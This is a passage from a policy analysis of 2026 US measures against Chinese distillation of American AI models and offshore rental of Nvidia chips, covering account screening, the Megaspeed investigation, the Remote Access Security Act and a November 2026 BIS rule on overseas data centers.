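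That is 42 real customers for every false account. To get the number of real customers below 24,000, the provider would need an error rate of about 1 in 4,000. It therefore makes sense to use the automatic signals first and ask only suspicious accounts for more information. Anthropic does roughly this. It can require identity documents when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

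The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This may be effective, but it is worrying when the suspicion is wrong. A customer who isn't told about the changes won't know to complain, as a banned customer would, and may put slightly worse code into a product.

Studying patterns also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep records and sometimes examine what people ask. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Some business customers use services that keep none of their text, and may have good reasons, such as protecting medical records. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide its requests. Requiring every provider to keep records would make such hiding harder, but it would also take this protection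 away from hospitals.

Renters of large amounts of computing power are easier to check. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, usually under a negotiated contract, and a data center has few such customers. Its staff can call each one, visit the offices and look up the owners. Ansari contrasts this with the huge number of small, often automated requests that a model provider receives. In the campaign described in Anthropic's June letter, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day. Accounts must have sent more than that while they were active, since Anthropic kept banning them, but 26 requests a day is ordinary for a programmer. At the later peak of Alibaba's campaign, some 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than 800 each, which is far easier to notice, at least until the operator spreads the work over more accounts.

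Providers could detect more false accounts by comparing records, since a network banned by one company may still have accounts with another. According to Just Security, American developers have shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allows. The article proposes official guidance, then a legal safe harbor for sharing narrow security information. Sharing would probably burden customers less than another identity check, although innocent people could be blocked by several companies at once.

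### The US response in 2026

In a White House memo on April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The memo was fairly careful about capability. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarizes it as saying that distilled products could appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The memo also promised to share information with companies, develop good practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

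The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* argued that the memo needed specific accountability measures and a policy on the chips that distillers use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 a day before the memo, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would have the government publish a list of companies that extract American models and consider them for the Entity List. It would also let the president freeze their property. The bill also covers foreign companies that knowingly create, sell or broker accounts to get around a model's location restrictions. It makes an exception for services that help people reach the internet for free expression, according to Legisletter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

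One objection is that the bill's definition of extraction relies on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. SUN MEDIA's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction before a company is listed, and to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. That seems a better basis for sanctions because it would exclude a researcher who only broke a contract. Just Security also warns that listing Chinese laboratories would burden American cloud companies, and that freezing the laboratories' property would create problems for firms that have built products on Chinese open models.

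The government could have used the Entity List without the bill. According to Uren, Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but the administration held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-model developer over distillation. That month, lawmakers from both parties proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). So for most of 2026 the government accused companies by name and helped American developers defend themselves, but imposed few direct penalties on the accused.

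### Controls on the countries that the accounts appear to come from

Moonshot's case is the clearest test of whether wider controls on third countries would help. The company used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies in either country, so a US law against selling them access there would have forbidden sales that Anthropic was already trying to prevent. The law might have made less strict sellers check their customers more carefully, but it would not have helped Anthropic identify Moonshot's accounts, which was the main difficulty.

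Cutting off everyone in Singapore and Japan, both friendly countries, would have closed most of those 5,380 accounts, but also the accounts of every real customer there. The network could then have moved elsewhere. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main groups of accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the other. The life-science platform connected through servers in the United States, so controls on third countries would not have caught it by its apparent location. Uren thinks the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably prevented Chinese distillation of those models, but only because it kept everyone else from using them too.

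A control aimed at the reseller looks more promising. The model-theft bill published by the U.S. Congress counts a company as an "entity of concern" if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a country such as China, or if it conducts an extraction attack, wherever it is based. Together with the provision on sellers of fraudulent accounts, this would let the United States penalize a reseller in Singapore without restricting Singapore. To identify the people behind the reseller, investigators would probably need company and bank records that only the local authorities can demand. This is a reason to seek help from governments such as Singapore's rather than treat their countries as suspect.

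Even that would not cover every case. The transcripts SenseTime bought came from users whose access may have been legitimate, and by the time a laboratory buys such transcripts, the model provider can no longer prevent their use by closing an account.

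## Renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centers

A laboratory that distills Claude through false accounts still needs chips to train its own model on Claude's answers. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not get a license to buy the best American chips could generally rent them in Malaysia or Indonesia, provided the chips' owner was not Chinese.

### What training abroad gives a company

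In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarizes. They planned to take the finished models back to China. The Journal reported that they rented about 300 servers. Nvidia's standard server holds eight chips, so the engineers probably used around 2,400 chips.

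Carrying training data by hand makes sense because the files are so large. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a dedicated line of one gigabit per second takes about 93 days. The finished model is much smaller. Even Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is only about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive.

A rental of that size is enough for serious work. If the chips were H100s, each could do about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job might use 40 percent of that. Reaching 10^25 operations, the amount CSIS gives for GPT-4, would take about four months:

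10^25 ÷ (2,400 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 10.4 million seconds ≈ 120 days

The 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights would take the same cluster more than three years.

The same company could open an OpenAI account and use a better model that day, but OpenAI could close the account. If the company trains its own model, it can run the model in China and sell it under its own name. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 switched off worldwide in an evening, but it could not do the same to a model stored in Shanghai.

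### Megaspeed

The most heavily investigated company in this business is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips and has its main data centers in Malaysia. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

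Megaspeed began as a spinoff of the Chinese company 7Road. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) calls 7Road a gaming company, while Senator Tom Cotton's letter to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton, 2025) describes it as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

The early reports on Megaspeed covered about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware. The company had planned to buy another $3.2 billion worth but stopped in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday found two employees there (The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). Thairath Online reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without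 explaining where the money came from.

In December 2026, Reuters described internal Megaspeed records with a much larger total of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026)). The 110 contracts all date from 2024 and 2025, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, reports $3.6 billion in deposits tied to an Alibaba unit. There was also an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

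Megaspeed probably did not receive $13.3 billion worth of chips. Contracts can fall through, and a company that buys servers and leases them to others may record the same hardware twice. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 for an H100, $13.3 billion would buy some 530,000 chips. Complete servers with newer chips cost more per chip, so the number would be lower even if every order were delivered.

Alibaba's deposits are also ambiguous. They could have been for rented capacity, which was lawful, or for hardware, which would have needed a license even if it went to an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore.

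### Rental, hidden ownership or smuggling

Megaspeed may have kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers. That was legal if Megaspeed was not itself Chinese. If its ultimate parent was in China, the headquarters test required a license for every advanced chip it bought, even if the chips never left Malaysia. Sending the chips on to China without a license would have been smuggling, whoever owned the company.

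Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia found no sign of diversion and said that a company based outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, with no shareholders in China. Former US officials told The New York Times that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned firms should have ruled out the sales anyway. Under the headquarters test, links that fell short of a Chinese parent were only a reason for the seller to ask more questions, though ruling out such sales may be sensible policy.

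The US government had doubts long before the public did. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) gave this timeline:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
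- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed when it told reporters in October 2025 that it had found no diversion. A supplier can stop sales as a precaution without having found diversion, but Nvidia's statement was more reassuring than its conduct.

Some evidence suggests that chips went missing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. A company that rents out chips has little reason to leave them unused, though chips can arrive before a data center is ready.

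Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* that police acting on an FBI request raided the subsidiary in Indonesia in early 2026 and found empty racks and no AI chips. The national police chief confirmed the FBI request but denied any search (Yunizar, 2026, *Kapolri Suyudi Akui Ada Permintaan FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed*), so the report of empty racks is weak evidence for now.

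Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips imported by Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). Later that month Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If the report is right, those chips were in mainland China and so were not an offshore rental, though they could have come from a supplier other than Megaspeed.

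Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count of serial numbers on site would do a lot to settle whether any chips were smuggled, but it would not show who had been using the chips.

### The Entity List

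Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported that BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on November 23. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any of them had diverted chips.

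One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to defend itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed faces no reported criminal charges, though the Justice Department says seventeen people have been charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

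Chris McGuire, who wants to bar Chinese companies from the most advanced models, questioned whether the listing would stop chip sales, because it lacks a footnote that BIS often adds to make clear that a ban covers foreign-made items. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover advanced chips made abroad. BIS seems to be right, because its foreign direct product rule for such chips applies to every destination.

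More importantly, the listing restricts only what Megaspeed can receive. It does not take back the chips Megaspeed already has or, by itself, stop the company from renting them to Chinese customers, although spare parts and software updates from American suppliers now generally need a license.

BIS listed the company seventeen months after its own agents had inspected it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other departments had been pushing for the listing and that "Commerce had the pen." President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. If that was the reason for the delay, the government chose not to use a legal power BIS already had, and wider rules for third countries would not have changed that choice.

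### How much Chinese computing runs abroad

Other rentals involve no suspicion of smuggling. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data center in Indonesia, where the Shanghai startup INF Tech was to use them. Aivres, an American server maker, had sold the chips, in 32 racks of 72, to the telecom company Indosat. The headquarters test did not apply because Indosat, which owned the hardware, was Indonesian, even though the eventual user was in Shanghai.

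ByteDance works on a far larger scale. It was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027, enough to power about 420,000 H100s if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. That is more than eight times the cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country. But the 628 megawatts was a forecast, and some of that power will run ordinary servers for TikTok and other services.

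Chinese companies may also own many chips abroad through subsidiaries. A single anonymous industry source quoted by fnnews (2026) estimated that up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had gone to Chinese buyers this way in the year before June 2026. That estimate excludes chips smuggled into China itself. Experts cited by The New York Times think smugglers have moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of those.

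These figures can't be added up because some count chips companies bought, others measure electricity they plan to use, and the same chips may appear in both. Together they make it plausible that Chinese companies use several hundred thousand advanced American chips abroad.

This computing's share of China's AI total is even less certain, because nobody outside China knows how much the country has at home. If Chinese companies use the equivalent of 400,000 H100s abroad, the share would be 29 percent with a million more at home, and 17 percent with two million. BIS would have had better data on the computing used abroad if it had kept the Diffusion Rule's country totals and customer lists.

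### What the law covered before November 2026

The headquarters test, in force since November 2023, was the main limit on Chinese companies' data centers abroad. Exporters had been unsure whether it still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended.

On Friday, May 29, 2026, an unsigned paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. That Sunday, BIS published the *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the test had never lapsed.

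Exporters that had sold to Chinese subsidiaries without a license in the meantime had therefore probably broken the law, and BIS pointed them to its procedure for self-reporting violations. But it let buyers that were "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, provided they otherwise complied with the EAR.

FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) reads this as an admission that American firms may have sold an untold number of chips to Chinese companies for over a year. BIS did not admit that any such sales occurred, and the number is unknown. But the criticism of the exemption is fair, because a company that obtained chips during the confusion could keep training models with them, which the controls are supposed to prevent. BIS may have worried about shutting down data centers in friendly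 countries that also served local customers.

The other important measure was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. It let the bureau approve, case by case, exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an older chip than Blackwell, and of other chips no more powerful than the H200. For each type of chip, the computing power going to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, and an American laboratory had to test each shipment.

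The rule also set terms for remote use. The exporter had to give BIS a list of intended rental customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, and describe how the buyer would check its customers. Military users and companies on the Entity List could not have remote access to the chips. A buyer that rented out the chips needed BIS's approval to pass on models trained on them to anyone not named in the license application. This last condition is unusual because it still applies to the model after the rental ends.

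None of these terms applied to a Malaysian company renting chips to ByteDance, because they were conditions of licenses for China, which the company did not need. The table shows how the rules treated different arrangements just before the November 2026 rule.

| Arrangement | License for the chips | Terms for remote users |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys Blackwell chips | Required; BIS presumes denial | None |
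| The subsidiary already has chips in its data center | Existing use may continue if the operator is bona fide | None |
| A Malaysian company buys chips and rents them to a Chinese company | Not required | Only the limits on weapons and military intelligence |
| A company in China buys H200s and rents them out | Required; BIS decides case by case | Named customers, customer checks, limits on sharing trained models |
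| A Malaysian company ships its chips on to China | Required; BIS presumes denial | None |

The rules led to some odd results. A Chinese company might get a license to receive H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would presumptively deny one if the same company wanted the chips in Malaysia, where American officials could inspect them more easily. BIS also asked for the names of remote users in China but not those of Chinese customers renting more powerful chips across Southeast Asia.

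It is hard to know whether the January terms work. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China under the new policy by February 24, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The terms also rely on lists that the Chinese buyer supplies, and BIS has few ways to check who logs in to a data center in China.

### Is renting safer than selling?

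When a company rents chips, the data center keeps them, so the customer cannot move them to a military laboratory. The data center can see how many chips the customer is using and for how long, whereas a buyer in China can run its own chips for years without anyone outside knowing what they do. The data center can also cut the customer off the same day if Washington blacklists the customer. Once the contract ends, the customer has to negotiate for the next generation of chips, so American suppliers keep some influence.

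However, cutting off a customer does not recover what it has already made. Developers save copies of a model throughout training. If a data center stopped the four-month job described above after three months, the customer could still leave with a model trained with three quarters of the planned computing and finish the training elsewhere. To prevent this, the provider would have to check the customer and the purpose before the job starts, or control what leaves the data center.

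Providers have little reason to do either unless a law requires it, because a customer that rents thousands of chips may account for much of their income. Many providers cannot see what their customers are training, and some customers would object to being watched. A more basic problem is that rental is easier to monitor only if the data center operator is honest. After two years of investigating Megaspeed, the US government has not said publicly where all of the company's chips are.

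The choice also depends on what would happen without the rental. If the Chinese company would otherwise receive the same chips in China, renting is clearly safer. The United States has been willing to consider selling H200s to China, so it is hard to argue that renting them in Malaysia is too dangerous. BIS does not normally let Chinese companies have Blackwell chips anywhere, so the alternative to renting those is mostly smuggling or weaker Chinese chips. Renting Blackwells abroad gives Chinese developers most of what the chip controls were meant to deny them, above all the ability to train their own advanced models.

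That supports limiting large rentals of the newest chips more than banning every Chinese customer. A startup that rents eight chips for a week cannot train a frontier model, while a contract for several thousand chips is large enough for a provider to investigate in advance. BIS took a similar view of scale in its November 2026 rule on overseas data centers.

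## The Remote Access Security Act

BIS can attach conditions to a license for chips, but it has no express power over renting them out. The Remote Access Security Act would provide that power by adding remote access to the 2018 law that authorizes the EAR, which already covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House and Senate have written different versions, and only the House version would clearly let BIS control the use of AI models as well as chips.

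### The House text

H.R. 2683, the House version of the *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US export jurisdiction from a different location than the item's. To meet the definition, the access must occur on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", and the Commerce Secretary must determine that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

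Because that finding is part of the definition, the law would not control anything until the Secretary made one. But the threshold is low, since the Secretary would not need an example of harm. The finding concerns the use of an item, so a single finding about a type of chip might cover every foreign person who uses it. The text does not name any countries, so both Tencent and a Canadian university would count as foreign persons.

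The Act leaves unclear whose state of mind the words "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent" describe. Read literally, they describe the foreign user, and a company that rents 2,000 chips would meet that standard because it rents them on purpose. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) interprets them as requiring at least negligence about whether someone is using the item remotely. Neither reading clearly protects a data center that checked a customer carefully but was fooled by forged papers. BIS could add that protection in its rules.

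The bill does not change the standard for criminal liability. Under the 2018 law, only willful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A merely careless provider would therefore risk civil penalties but not prison. BIS could also ban an offender from using controlled chips over a network or renting them out.

Nothing in the bill's text requires the administration to act, although Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, told the House that it "demands that the administration act", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS would have to decide which items to cover, who would need a license and how to judge applications, according to Latham & Watkins. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

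### From the House vote to the defense bill

The House passed H.R. 2683 on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. That version covered only items on the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives sensitive items such as advanced chips their own classifications. The 2026 version covers everything subject to the EAR.

Some members may not have realized how broad H.R. 2683 was. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by persons of concern from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That limit appears in the Senate version but not in H.R. 2683.

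The Senate version, S. 3519, went to the Banking Committee in December 2025, and the Senate has not passed it. Its provisions may still become law through the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 the House sponsor, Michael Lawler, proposed adding his bill's text to the House defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In July a different measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was added to the Senate defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

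On December 3, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip-export bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the final defense package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, which Senator Dave McCormick, the lead sponsor of S. 3519, supports. Congressional leaders had not published the package by December 4, so it was unclear how closely that language followed either version of the Remote Access Security Act.

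### The narrower Senate text

U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the text of S. 3519, gives BIS much less room:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and subsidiaries of companies headquartered there |
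| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | The same, but only outside the United States |
| Services | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure |
| Finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

The Senate's examples of a serious risk include training a model that makes it substantially easier to build weapons of mass destruction, or one that evades human control. But the Secretary would have to find that the use of the item had already demonstrated such a risk. That finding may come too late, because a customer keeps the model it has trained. The Secretary could perhaps rely on what people had done with similar chips, but the text is unclear on this.

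S. 3519 covers only cloud infrastructure, a limit that comes from NIST's definitions of cloud services. A customer of an infrastructure service rents processors and storage and runs whatever software it likes on them. On a platform service, the provider manages the machines and the customer brings its own programs and data. With software as a service, the customer uses the provider's finished program.

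The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers this too narrow, since a company can also train a model on a managed platform. The objection is persuasive because the chips are the same and the customer can leave with the same model. A provider could therefore keep a restricted customer by moving it to a managed service. The institute recommends adding platforms, including any service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model, but would keep the limit to items on the Commerce Control List.

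### Whether each text reaches model access

The House text appears to cover both compute rental and model access. The law firm Baker McKenzie and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy both read it as including software as a service, the NIST category closest to a model that customers use through an app or programming interface.

The government would then no longer have to argue, as it did in June, that a model's developer exports or releases the model by letting foreigners use it. It would only have to show that a foreigner used a controlled item over a network. Anthropic could still dispute that a model is an item under export law, but the chips that run it certainly are, and every prompt uses them. With a finding of serious risk, BIS could repeat the June order's worldwide cutoff with a much stronger legal basis.

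The Senate text, S. 3519, covers only compute rental. Someone who sends prompts to Claude uses Anthropic's software and cannot run their own on Anthropic's chips. BIS also removed model weights from the Commerce Control List in November. The bill would therefore not affect OpenAI's and Google's sales of model access to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore.

The institute's amendment might blur this line, because a customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure could be said to "operate" it. If Congress wanted only to close the gap in compute rental, it would need to add to the amendment that using a developer's hosted model does not count as operating it.

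The institute does not consider the risk of overreach a reason to leave software services out of the bill. It argues that Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not control, which would reduce the government's need to stretch laws that do not fit AI models. That would be better than either current text, because the House version would give BIS power over models with hardly any limits and the Senate version would leave the June dispute unresolved.

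### A Malaysian cloud company with a Chinese-owned customer

If a Malaysian cloud company owned several thousand Blackwell chips and rented them to a Singaporean firm whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, neither the cloud company nor its customer would need a license on the day the bill became law. The Secretary would first have to make the finding of serious risk, and BIS would have to write a rule.

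Under the House text, BIS could require a license from either company. The chips are subject to the EAR even in Malaysia, and the Singapore firm is a foreign person regardless of who owns it. The text covers people who use an item remotely and, in several places, those who provide the access. BIS would probably require the cloud company to get the license, because it has the billing records and can cut the customer off.

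Under the Senate text, the Malaysian company would need the license, because BIS's new power would cover providing access to persons of concern. The Singapore firm is a person of concern because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The firm could also face penalties for using the chips without authorization. But if it used a managed training platform, nobody would need a license. Nobody would need one either if the firm belonged to a Singaporean family with no tie to the four countries. The House text would still let BIS require a license in that case.

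Both texts may fail to cover a customer who travels to the chips. Engineers working inside the Malaysian data center would be in the same location as the chips, so their access would not be remote. The bill might therefore not have covered the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in 2025. If "location" means the country rather than the building, the gap is much larger, because the Shenzhen group could open its office in Malaysia instead of Singapore. A court might reject that reading, but Congress could rule it out by adding a few words.

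Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring cases against companies outside the United States. BIS's strongest leverage over the Malaysian company would probably be its need for more American chips.

### Supporters and cloud providers

Supporters want the same rule for renting chips as for buying them. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), whose signers include Chris McGuire, cites a report that Tencent had secured the use of 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company, Datasection. Tencent could lawfully rent those chips but not buy them.

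The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would add about 60 percent to its advanced AI computing. If these figures are roughly right, China has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s at home and rents more than a third of its total.

The letter also makes a military argument, citing a study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study found that close to three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. This is a good reason not to limit controls to known military companies, but it does not show that any of those suppliers trained their systems on rented American chips.

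The main problem for cloud providers is that their compliance systems assume selling computing power is not an export. They have relied on that assumption for nearly twenty years, and the bill could significantly disrupt those systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Providers would need to know more about their customers. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing access while BIS considers a license application. A delayed license for remote access could shut down a service that is already running, whereas a delayed chip shipment makes the buyer wait for new equipment.

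The bill's rules would also apply to foreign clouds that use American chips, which would reduce the disadvantage to American cloud companies. Only clouds that use non-American chips could avoid the rules, and those chips are weaker.

FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, argues in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), that closing the loophole requires making providers run know-your-customer checks. Neither bill mandates these checks, though BIS could make them a condition of a license or an exemption.

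A lighter proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill's sponsors say that American companies need legal clarity before they report customers. The bill could help providers that already want to cooperate, but a data center that earns much of its income from one Chinese customer has little reason to volunteer a report. The rental to Tencent also was not misuse under the law at the time.

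### Whether BIS already had the power

In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a press release from his office, Senator McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train AI models on chips under US jurisdiction. FDD Action repeated the claim on June 25, 2026, while the Commerce Department was enforcing a license requirement for remote use of Anthropic's models.

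If McCormick is right about chips, the June order looks hard to defend, because a customer who rents chips controls far more of the technology than one who types questions into Fable 5. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy finds it unclear whether the order was consistent with BIS's current powers. The bill's wording also suggests the power is new. Both texts list remote access separately from exports, which would be unnecessary if "export" already included it.

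One reply is that Congress would only confirm a power BIS already has. Several supporters were more cautious than McCormick. Amo told the House that current law does not "explicitly cover" remote access, and the letter to the Senate says the 2018 law does not explicitly authorize BIS to regulate it. Baker McKenzie notes that, under BIS's 2025 guidance, access to chips for AI training could already need a license in some cases. The June order also relied partly on existing military-intelligence provisions.

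This reply works for access with a known link to weapons or military intelligence, because BIS has claimed power over some such services since 2009. It is much weaker for an order covering every foreign user. The bill is useful even if BIS already has some power, because a provider facing prosecution needs to know where that power ends. In November 2026, BIS used its power over chip exports to reach large rentals, but that power does not give it the same direct authority over access to chips already installed.

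The bill is nevertheless weak evidence against the June order. American courts give little weight to what later lawmakers think an older law means, especially when Congress has not passed their bill. McCormick was also talking about chips. Passing the bill could matter more. The House text would give future orders like the one in June a clear legal basis. The Senate text could make them harder to defend, because a court might conclude that Congress had considered remote access and chosen to leave AI models out.

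## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

In November 2026, BIS restricted large rentals of American chips without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. Its new rule requires a license to supply a chip if the supplier knows that a data center will use it to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. It still does not treat renting out a chip as an export. Both license requirements took effect on November 19.

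### Licenses for data centers with Chinese customers

The rule's first requirement, in new section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips. Morrison Foerster explains that these suppliers need a license if they know, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The requirement depends on who the data center's customers are, so the data center can be in any foreign country and belong to anyone. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described the restriction as covering data centers in countries under an arms embargo, but chips going there already needed a license.

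Servers that contain the chips and related software and technology also need a license. Foreign-made goods are often exempt from the EAR if American parts make up only a small share of their value, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review rental applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales, since it normally presumes denial when a Chinese company's subsidiary wants to buy the same chips. If BIS approves a rental, it could attach conditions on remote users, as it did in January for H200 chips going to China.

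The rule still applies if a data center installs the chips first and looks for Chinese customers later. If it starts providing them with more than the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. Although the chips do not move, the EAR treat a change of end use within a country as a transfer. The requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original purchase, such as one that took over the building and its servers from a bankrupt company.

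Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests the main penalty is losing access to new chips, which matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may dispute that they did anything wrong before November.

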